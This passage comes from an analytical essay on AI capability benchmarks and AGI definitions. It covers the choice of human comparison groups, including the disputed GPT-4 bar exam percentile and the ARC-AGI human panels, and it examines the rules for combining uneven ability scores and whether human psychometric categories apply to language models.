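In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole digital profession. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, and often has to cope when the client changes his mind halfway through.

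### Short scores and long work

In 2025, AI systems could do well on short tasks without succeeding at long projects. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, reading and writing, and planning, but no agent tested on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) matched the professional's work on more than 2.5% of projects.

The direction of change was more consistent, with scores on short tests, METR's time horizons and the RLI's automation rates all rising from 2025 to 2026. A tester who knew only that a new model did better on short tasks could reasonably have guessed that it would also do better on long ones, but could not have told whether it could complete a freelance project.

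It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from length itself. The RLI's projects are longer than exam questions, but they also require more visual skill and more use of specialised software, and language models are weak at both even in short tasks. METR's tasks are a better guide because they stay mostly within one field. Success on them falls as they get longer, but longer programming tasks also tend to be harder in other ways. A cleaner experiment would join short tasks that a model already passes into longer ones, with each step depending on the one before, and measure how quickly success falls.

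### Why testers avoid long tasks

Long tasks are expensive, mainly because people must be paid to do them. Burnell and colleagues want a large sample of adults to do every task. A typical RLI project takes 25 hours, so a sample of 400 people would need 10,000 hours to do it, or about five years of full-time work for one person. At the average RLI project price of $600, the human results for that one project would cost $240,000. This gives designers of frameworks that rely on percentiles a strong reason to use only tasks that take minutes.

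The benchmarks with long tasks avoid this by not measuring percentiles. The RLI compares the AI with one professional per project, and METR needs only enough people to estimate how long a task takes. Google DeepMind's levels require knowing whether a system is at the 50th or the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which neither benchmark can show.

Testing the AI is also slow. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model and looks for cases where the model got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Human reviewers then check those cases. The process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks and some tasks need repairs. In the RLI, people must judge every finished project, since no answer key can cover an architect's drawing or an animated film.

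Month-long tasks would be even harder to use. The people who provide the comparison would need a month to finish them, and developers might release a better model in the meantime. Testers could also run fewer tasks, which would make the result less certain. If a system completes seven out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A definition of AGI that required reliable month-long work would be closer to what many people expect from the term, but with so few tasks, nobody could say with much confidence whether a system had met it.

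## Which humans the system is compared with

Besides choosing tasks, testers have to choose people to take the same test. This choice alone can move a system up or down two levels on Google DeepMind's scale.

Suppose a system scores 80 on a test of legal writing. If people's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely the scores spread), a score of *x* has the percentile

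$$100 \times \Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With invented figures for three groups, the results are:

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Percentile of a score of 80 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60 | 15 | 91st | Expert |
| Skilled adults | 75 | 10 | 69th | Competent |
| Top specialists | 85 | 5 | 16th | Below Competent |

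The system gave the same answers in all three cases. Google DeepMind's levels use the second group for comparison, but a tester who counted only experienced lawyers as skilled would be using a group closer to the third.

### Whom each group leaves out

Morris and colleagues compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. This is sensible for a task like translation, where people who speak only one language would score near zero. But it isn't clear how much skill is enough. For example, someone who took one programming course ten years ago might or might not count as a programmer.

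The group also changes from task to task. A system that is Competent at everyday conversation matches an ordinary adult, while one that is Competent at tax law matches a typical tax lawyer, who has years of training. Suppose 5% of adults can program, and all of them outscore everyone who can't. A system at percentile *q* among programmers is then at this percentile among all adults:

$$100 - 0.05\,(100 - q)$$

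The median programmer is at the 97.5th percentile of all adults in programming skill, and the worst is at the 95th. If testers compared systems with all adults, a system that could barely program would be rated Expert.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the system with "a well-educated adult", which leaves out most of the world's population. The phrase also describes one person, so a system's score can't be given as a percentile until someone tests a group of such people. Well-educated adults also differ a lot in what they know. For example, many historians have forgotten the calculus they learned.

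Burnell and colleagues require the people a system is compared with to have an upper secondary education, because they want to know how the system will do in situations that call for adult knowledge and formal schooling. This requirement excludes people who left school early, including some who are very good at their jobs. It also doesn't specify a country, and a representative sample of Norwegians would probably score differently from one of Indians.

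Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that AI researchers often compare systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers. They propose the whole world population as the reference group. Nobody has tested a representative sample of that population, so they use language models to estimate how it would perform. A model receives a question, the share of a known group that answered it correctly, and a description of that group. It then predicts the share of the world population that would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, language and health.

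Romero and colleagues tested this method by having models predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning questions, but by 12 to 16 points on an international school test of mathematics and science. On that test, the subgroup's unadjusted results correlated better with the full sample's (about 0.83) than the models' predictions did (0.5 to 0.7). So the method doesn't yet seem reliable where countries differ most, which is where it is needed to estimate results for the whole world.

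Another drawback of a world sample is that it includes young children and people in cognitive decline. A system could score well above the sample's average and still do worse than most working adults.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which gives half its points for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles.

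Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, found no source for the percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The figure is close to what an unofficial conversion chart gives for the February exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile again for other groups:

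| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | About 95th | About 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

His abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam in the last row. His chart lists 48th for a slightly higher score of 300.

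The last two rows are estimates, because the full distribution of first-timers' scores isn't public. Martínez assumed a bell curve with their published average and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. On this curve, about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Among those who passed, the share below GPT-4 is therefore

$$\frac{62 - 31}{100 - 31} \approx 45\%$$

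The researchers who originally tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* The exact figures could well be wrong, but the drop in the last row doesn't depend on the bell curve, because removing only people who scored lower than GPT-4 from the group always lowers GPT-4's percentile.

The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* reports that Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time test-takers, or with those who passed if the percentile is supposed to show how it compares with a lawyer. For this exam, "skilled adults" also most naturally means people who passed. Compared with them, GPT-4 fell just short of Competent, while OpenAI's figure would have made it Expert. Even this group was just starting out, since experienced lawyers rarely retake the exam.

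### When a panel solves every task

ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, its second set of coloured-grid puzzles, with two human scores. A "human panel" scored 100%, meaning at least two people had solved each puzzle. The average test-taker scored 60%.

The first figure holds by design. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public on a larger pool of puzzles, showed each of the final puzzles to between two and ten people, and dropped those that fewer than two people solved. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a chance *p* of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is

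$$1 - (1-p)^{10} - 10p(1-p)^9$$

If ten people each have an independent chance *p* of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.8% when *p* is 60%, and 85% when *p* is 30%. So a panel can easily solve every puzzle even if none of its members comes close to doing so. The AI counterpart would be ten models, with a puzzle counted as solved if at least two of them solved it. Comparing one model with the panel's 100% score holds it to a standard that perhaps no single person meets.

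The reported human average also varies. Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 75% of attempts, averaged by puzzle, or 66% if each test grid counts separately (some puzzles have more than one). A model that scored 65% would be above the average in the launch announcement but below both of these.

The first version of the puzzles had the same problem. Two people who tried its hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online tried each public puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. But ARC Prize puts the average person's score at 64%. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% with less computing power and 88% with more. Both scores were above the average person's and below the two testers', though the scores come from different sets of puzzles.

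ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, with 458 people at a testing centre in San Francisco. It again reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, after the designers removed or revised those that were too hard. A typical person does much less well. In the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

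AI systems also get points for using few actions. ARC Prize first compared them with the second-best human player on each level, then switched to the median player because a single lucky run could set the old standard. The switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time, but a perfect score now means matching a typical player rather than roughly matching the best ones.

### Percentiles near the top

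The same gain in percentile can require a larger improvement in ability near the top of the range than in the middle. In the invented example, going from the 50th to the 60th percentile of all adults takes about 4 more points on the test, while going from the 90th to the 99th takes about 16. On the bar exam, Martínez estimates that raising a score from 280 to 290 moves a first-time test-taker from the 41st percentile to the 53rd, but raising it from 360 to 370 moves her only from the 98th to the 99th. A model whose score rises at a steady rate can therefore seem to improve quickly in the middle of the range and barely improve near the top.

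Romero and colleagues replace percentiles with levels based on how rare success is. On the basic version of their scale, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and so on. This spreads out scores at the top of the range. But when they checked existing difficulty ratings against their estimates for the world population, each step up cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 5 for knowledge and 17 for attention. They would therefore have to adjust the scale separately for each ability before comparing a system's levels across abilities.

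Showing that a system outperforms nearly everyone also requires a very large sample. If a system outscores all *n* people in a random sample, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3/*n* of the population would beat it. With 1,000 people, that limit is 0.3%, or more than 15 million of the world's adults. No practical sample can show that a system "outperforms 100% of humans", the requirement for Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level.

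Chess is an exception because tournaments have already identified the best players, whereas there is no world ranking for a task such as explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient. A program that reliably beats the world chess champion is very probably better than every human player, so the Superhuman rating of the chess program Stockfish is easy to defend.

Researchers often use "superhuman" much more loosely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that language models have reached "superhuman" performance on many benchmarks in the sense that they exceed average human accuracy. *SEER* (2025), a test of finding the words in a text that express an emotion, shows how much average and best human performance can differ as standards. Three online workers marked each text. Many models beat the workers' average, but only one beat the best of the three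 answers to each text, and it did so only slightly, on one of the two tasks.

Whether a system is "better than the best human" also depends on how many humans took part. Ignoring ties, a system exactly as good as the people in a group of *n* has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of beating the best of them. That chance is 25% with three people and 9% with ten.

A high score can also come from a poor answer key. *HUME* (2025) compares people with 13 models that convert text into numbers for jobs such as sorting and searching. People came fourth overall, but many of the clear differences between people and models were on datasets where the human annotators often disagreed. On such a dataset, a model may score higher than people by learning the labeling habits of whoever wrote the answer key.

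### Pay, time and tools

The human score also depends on how the group is tested. The ARC-AGI-2 study paid people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The bonus rewards effort, but it also gives people a reason to skip hard puzzles for easier ones. Chollet and colleagues counted a task as attempted if a person looked at it for more than five seconds, so the averages may understate what people could do with more time and no reason to hurry.

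Online workers may not pay attention, and their stated qualifications can be a poor guide to their performance. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and language models can tell if "they" refers to one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Local students in a pilot study got 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would count as better than human if compared with the online workers, but not if compared with the students. The paper concludes that the online workers were probably unsuitable for its purpose of comparing models with student assistants.

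*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, set up its human comparison much more carefully. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They had the same time limits and computing budgets as the AI systems, and the same AI model wrote the code for both, so slow programmers weren't at a disadvantage. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This keeps AI judgement out of the human scores, but many researchers now work with such help, so a system that beats these experts might still lose to them when they have it. The human score for each task is the best of at least two attempts, which is harder to beat than an average.

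An AI system's score also depends on how it is prepared. Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, first with only a request to answer them and then with detailed instructions and worked examples. Its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, moving it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile among people who passed. Human candidates usually spend weeks practising on old questions, so the second version may be fairer, but a tester should report both.

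Selection can also distort measurements of how long tasks take people. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons like METR's, but for models that answer without first reasoning step by step. It recruited people through its researchers' professional networks, and they solved 495 of 733 problems. It used only correct attempts to calculate the times. If the people who failed would have needed much longer to succeed, the measured times are shorter than a typical member of the group would need.

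### What reviewers recommend

According to Romero and colleagues, reviews of human baselines have found studies using small or convenience samples, giving people and models different versions of a test, and reporting results without margins of error. *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a related review by Mei, Hsu and colleagues, covers 284 papers in which people graded the quality of long texts, and found that many left out important details of how the grading was done. Readers need much the same information about graders as about test-takers.

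*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any important differences between the human test and the AI test, and justify using a human score that isn't an average. Those with no human results should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against this standard and found noticeable gaps.

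These recommendations leave open which group is the right one, but they are easy to follow and would let readers judge for themselves. If OpenAI had written "90th percentile of February test-takers, most of whom had failed before", few people would have taken the figure as a comparison with lawyers. Developers could go further and publish each person's score, education and occupation. Readers could then work out a system's percentile within any group that had enough people in the sample.

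## Combining uneven scores into one verdict

Even when testers agree on the tasks and the people, they still need a rule for combining many scores into one result. The result depends heavily on this rule when scores are as uneven as those Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-5. They gave the model 10 out of 10 for reading and writing and for mathematics, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning, 6 for auditory processing, 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, 3 for speed, and 0 for long-term memory storage.

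The average of these scores is 57%. Leaving out memory storage, where the model scored 0, raises the average to 63% (57 out of 90). Judging the model by its weakest ability gives 0. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is also 0 because one of the scores is 0.

### Changing the weights

Many well-known collections of AI tests use a plain average by default, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). But equal weights are only a convention. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that tests in a benchmark, unlike voters in an election, need not count equally, and that the benchmark's creator may choose the weights arbitrarily.

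If each of the ten abilities can have any weight from 5% to 15%, as long as the weights add up to 100%, GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-4's anywhere from 15.5% to 38.5%. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 under any of these weights because it scored at least as high on every ability, but its distance from 100% depends heavily on the weights chosen.

Averages are also easy to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* finds that a developer's best strategy for overtaking a rival is to train first on the tests with the largest possible gains. With ten tests, a model that is 2 points behind on average needs 20 more points in total, and it could gain all of them on one test. The developer therefore has little reason to work on a difficult weakness like memory storage if points are easier to gain elsewhere.

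Some researchers would replace averages with voting. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) objects that averaging treats very different measurements as if they were on the same scale, and proposes treating each test's ranking of the models as a vote. However, *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and Hardt, who applied Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems, and found a trade-off between the diversity of the tests and the stability of the ranking. A more basic problem for defining AGI is that some model always ranks first, even if all of them perform badly.

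### Rules that punish weaknesses

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the generalized means. For *n* scores *s*, the generalized mean with exponent *p* is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* is 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to negative infinity.

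The exponent sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. GPT-5 scored 9 for general knowledge and 3 for speed. If none of the ten scores were zero, a small gain in speed would raise the total by

$$\left(\frac{9}{3}\right)^{1-p}$$

times as much as an equal gain in knowledge. The two gains are worth the same when *p* is 1, but the gain in speed is worth three times as much when *p* is 0 and nine times as much when *p* is −1.

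The next table shows what happens to GPT-5's total if its score for memory storage rises and nothing else changes.

| Rule | Storage 0 | Storage 1 | Storage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*p* = 1) | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 49% | 54% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 37% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% | 30% |

The geometric mean is appealing because it heavily penalizes a system that can't retain anything new, a serious handicap that barely lowers the average. But GPT-5's first point for memory storage would raise its geometric mean by 49 percentage points, while the second would add only about 3 more. A grader's decision on that first point could therefore determine whether GPT-5 appears to be about halfway to AGI or nowhere near it.

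All these rules for combining scores give 100% only to a system with full marks on all ten abilities, so changing the rule or the weights can't change which systems meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Fourati's coherence measure

Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST, a Saudi university, tries to avoid choosing an exponent. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, he averages the generalized mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

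$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". Fourati thinks lower exponents would make the score depend almost entirely on the weakest ability. He used the first version of GPT-5's profile, which totaled 58%.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
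| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's should be 0. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which he describes as the smallest competence a test could detect. His result matches a replacement value of one-millionth of full marks. With one-thousandth, the mean would be 31%, and with one-billionth, 8%. No test of memory is precise enough to justify choosing one of these values over the others.

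The combined score is much less sensitive to the floor, and would still be about 22% without one. It depends more on the range of exponents. When any ability has a score of zero, the negative exponents, which make up half of the range, contribute almost nothing. Averaging over exponents from 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-5 about 45%.

A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get about 38% on Fourati's measure, ranking below a system that scored 40% on all ten. That order could be right if the missing ability were reasoning, but it seems wrong if it were, say, speed.

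As outside evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that its 24% for GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, the coloured-grid puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the puzzles test something much narrower than the ten abilities. The match also couldn't have lasted, because the best systems have since passed 90% on the puzzles, while any system with a zero for memory storage would still be limited to about 38% on Fourati's measure.

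He also applied the measure to four models' results on 17 ordinary benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored at least 23% on all of them, got a combined 67%, compared with a plain average of 72%. The way scores are combined can also change which model is ahead. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (40% against 42%). The main reason is a test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%.

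Claude leads GPT-5.1 by more on the harmonic mean, 17% to 11%, but more of that lead comes from a set of contest mathematics problems on which Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. When a rule gives this much weight to a difference of 0.6 points, luck can easily raise a model's overall score.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

Fourati assumes that all ten abilities are essential and that none can replace another. He argues that human abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point with an engine analogy, even though their own score adds the parts together.

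People can make up for weaknesses. A lawyer with a poor memory can take careful notes, and a slow reader with good judgement can choose which documents to read. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, later scored above average on an IQ test. It would be absurd for a rule to give him an overall intelligence of zero because of his memory. But he needed care for the rest of his life, so an average that hardly changed would also be misleading.

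AI systems also make substitutions. For example, developers use very long inputs to make up for a model's lack of stored memories. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. That objection is good for long projects but much weaker for a task that takes an afternoon.

The right exponent probably depends on the work. Suppose a system's score on each ability were its chance of success whenever a job called for that ability. If each job needed just one of the ten abilities, and all ten were needed equally often, GPT-5 would succeed at 57% of jobs, which is its plain average. If every job needed all ten, it would always fail. Real jobs are somewhere in between, and the exponent is mostly a guess until researchers estimate where. They could do this by comparing systems that have the same average but different degrees of unevenness,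 and checking which ones do better at long, varied projects.

### What share of tasks is enough?

Google DeepMind's levels require a system to reach a given percentile on "most" tasks. A system that reaches it on 85 tasks out of 100 would qualify for the level if "most" meant at least 80%, but not if it meant at least 90%. Morris and colleagues mention 90% as an example but hesitate to set a figure.

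More careful testing might not settle the matter. If the 100 tasks were a random sample from a much longer list, the system's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%, which includes both pass marks.

A pass mark also doesn't show how badly a system fails. One system might miss the required percentile by a single point on each of the 15 remaining tasks, while another might be unable to attempt them. Counting the abilities on which GPT-5 reaches a certain score has the same problem. GPT-5 scored at least 5 out of 10 on five abilities, which isn't a majority, but it scored at least 4 on eight.

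An alternative to a single pass mark is to define several degrees of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, has five. The fourth requires a system to operate across the majority of human cognitive domains, and the fifth requires all of them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for treating every system as either narrow or general. Their scheme would put the system that passes 85 tasks below full generality without requiring a choice between an 80% and a 90% pass mark. But their fourth level is very wide, since it includes systems that cover 51% of domains and systems that cover 99%.

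*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a proposal to measure capability and generality separately. Capability is how difficult a task the system can manage on average, and generality depends on how the tasks it can solve are distributed. A fully general system handles every kind of task up to the same level of difficulty. A child who could do all easy tasks and no hard ones would have high generality and low capability, while GPT-5's profile suggests high capability and low generality. With separate measures, strength in one doesn't offset weakness in the other, but testers would need a way to compare difficulty across different kinds of tasks, such as a memory task and a geometry problem.

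### Above the median at everything

The strictest common rule requires a system to reach the pass mark on every ability. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that scores above the human median on all ten of their cognitive faculties, and write that it can match the abilities of at least half the people in the sample. Very few people could score above the median on all ten, although the system sounds like a typical person when described this way.

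Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, the share above the median on all ten would be

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024} \approx 0.1\%$$

The faculties aren't independent, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Each of a person's scores is then the sum of a part shared by all ten faculties and a part specific to that faculty, with equal spread. She is above the median on all ten if every specific part is greater than the shared part with its sign reversed. These are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, so the chance that one particular draw is the lowest is

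$$\frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that in human test batteries, a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. If ten faculties are equally correlated at 0.5, that component accounts for 55%. As its share rises from 40% to 60%, the proportion of people above the median on all ten rises from about 4% to 11%.

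A system exactly at the median on all ten faculties has a typical average but is unusually free of weaknesses. If scores on the faculties have correlations of 0.5 with each other, about 9% of people would beat the system on every faculty and another 9% would lose to it on every faculty. The other 82% would be better at some things and worse at others. The system matches or beats half the sample on each faculty, but the people in that half change from one faculty to the next.

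Burnell and colleagues also write that a system below the median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, about 91% of people have significant cognitive weaknesses. Under the same assumptions, a typical person's weakest faculty is at about the 14th percentile. To check whether a system is more uneven than people are, a tester could compare its lowest percentile with the 14th instead of the 50th.

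Only about one person in 100,000 would meet the stricter version, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. A definition of AGI can reasonably demand more than any individual achieves, since people rely on each other to cover their weaknesses, but the result shouldn't then be described as matching an ordinary human.

### One number or a profile

There is a serious case for a single score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 language models' results on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites an earlier analysis in which the figure was 65.6%. If a model that does well on one test usually does well on the rest, a single number gives readers most of what they need to know about how models differ.

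This may be less true of newer models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that one component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason step by step began to appear. The samples had only eight and four models, respectively, so the drop could be due to chance.

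High correlations also don't show that models lack serious gaps. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* acknowledges that the 75% may be high partly because many of the benchmarks measure the same thing. These analyses also only detect differences between models. If every model scores zero for memory storage, the analyses miss that gap, and a single factor could still explain all the variation in scores.

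For this reason, people who disagree about how to combine scores mostly agree that developers should publish the profile. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it, and Morris and colleagues want developers to document a model's mixture of levels. Fourati concedes that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence. With the profile, a hospital that needs good memory and a translation agency that doesn't can each weight the scores to suit their needs.

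A profile also has to be detailed enough to show weaknesses within a score. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning consists of full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and no marks for adaptation. Fourati recalculated this score as a weighted geometric mean and got 19%. If the model had passed the one-point adaptation task, the same calculation would have given 76%. A reader who sees the separate results can understand the weakness without choosing between these figures.

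Some people, such as the judges of a forecasting question, still need a yes-or-no answer. They should publish their rule before anyone tests the system, because anyone who already has GPT-5's scores can choose a respectable formula that gives 0%, 24% or 63%.

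## Whether human ability categories apply to machines

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. The marks summarise its results on a set of tests, but the name of the category suggests something more, that the model has the ability people use when they do mathematics. This further claim depends on an argument of the following form:

1. In people, high scores on these tests indicate a certain ability.
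2. The machine gets high scores on the tests.
3. So the machine has that ability.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless the tests also measure the same thing in machines as in people, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) objects that AI researchers often interpret scores without checking this condition. It compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

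### When the same score means something different

A digit-span test measures how many digits a person can repeat in order after hearing them once. Most adults manage about seven. The memory that holds the digits also holds the steps of a mental calculation and the beginning of a long sentence, so people with a long digit span tend to do somewhat better at other mental tasks.

In a memory-span test, a language model receives the whole list of digits in its context window, the text it can process at once, and might repeat 500 digits as easily as seven. Its score would then be weak evidence of whether it could follow a complicated argument, because the limit that connects the two abilities in people doesn't apply to it. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found no memory-span test in regular use for models and suggested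 the context window as a rough proxy. But the window's size doesn't measure how well a model can work with the text it takes in.

*M3GIA* (2024), a benchmark based on CHC theory, also singles out memory and processing speed as abilities that work differently in models. A test can also understate a model's ability. GPT-5 may have lost points for reasoning on Raven's puzzles because it had trouble seeing the shapes.

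### How psychologists check for invariance

Suppose a vocabulary test includes many baseball terms. An American and an Indian with equally large vocabularies will probably get different scores, so the test is not invariant between the two countries. In the formal definition that Sühr and colleagues use, ξ is a person's true ability, *X* is the test score, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores:

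$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

In other words, two people with the same ability must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever groups they belong to.

Nobody can observe ξ directly, so psychologists estimate how each question relates to it. A simple model of the score on question *i* is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here λ is the question's loading, α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is everything else, including luck. Psychologists fit the model to each group separately. They check whether the same questions cluster together in both groups, then whether the loadings match, then whether the values of α match.

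The last check matters for comparing scores between groups. Suppose a test has a loading of 10 in both groups, but α is 50 in one and 40 in the other. A person with an ability of 1 scores 60 in the first group and 50 in the second. The test still ranks people correctly within each group, but comparisons between the groups are off by 10 points.

If a test fails these checks, either it works badly for one group or the ability itself differs between the groups. The checks can't show which explanation is right.

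### Why the check is hard to do with models

The method needs a sample from each group, and it isn't clear what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variations on a few originals. Models also change so quickly that a sample may soon be out of date.

Some researchers instead treat one model as a population and question it many times. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. The statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is supposed to indicate open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in people but 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variation in answers to it that open-mindedness explained, about 36% for people and 6% for GPT-4.

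This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 470 people had different personalities, while the 100 sets of answers came from one model and differed mostly by chance. GPT-4's answers to 18 of the 60 statements never varied. Low loadings are expected from such data. However, Sühr and colleagues report that giving the model different personas to play didn't produce invariance either. In an earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), the same group concluded that either the models lack personality in the human sense or the tests don't measure it in them.

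Other studies of questionnaires have had similar results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers could look consistent by the usual measure of reliability even though the five personality traits found in people were missing. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and some were negatively correlated with it.

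These are good reasons not to assume invariance, but they are only indirect evidence about ability tests. Unlike a questionnaire in which a model describes itself, a calculus exam has correct answers, and no model can pass it by agreeing with everything.

Ability tests may not be invariant even between models. MMLU, the multiple-choice test on the second Metaculus list, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If training on legal questions raises a model's accuracy in law by 10 percentage points, the model gains about 176 correct answers. The same improvement in chemistry would add only about 30. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that the legal training had raised the model's general intelligence.

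### Differences between people and parts of a mind

Because CHC theory's factors describe how people differ from one another, they need not correspond to separate parts of any one person's mind.

Cars illustrate the difference. In a large sample of cars, price, top speed and engine size would correlate, and factor analysis might combine them into a single factor that a researcher could call "luxury". But that factor would not correspond to any one part of a car. Conversely, if every car in the sample had equally good brakes, the analysis would produce no braking factor, although every car needs brakes.

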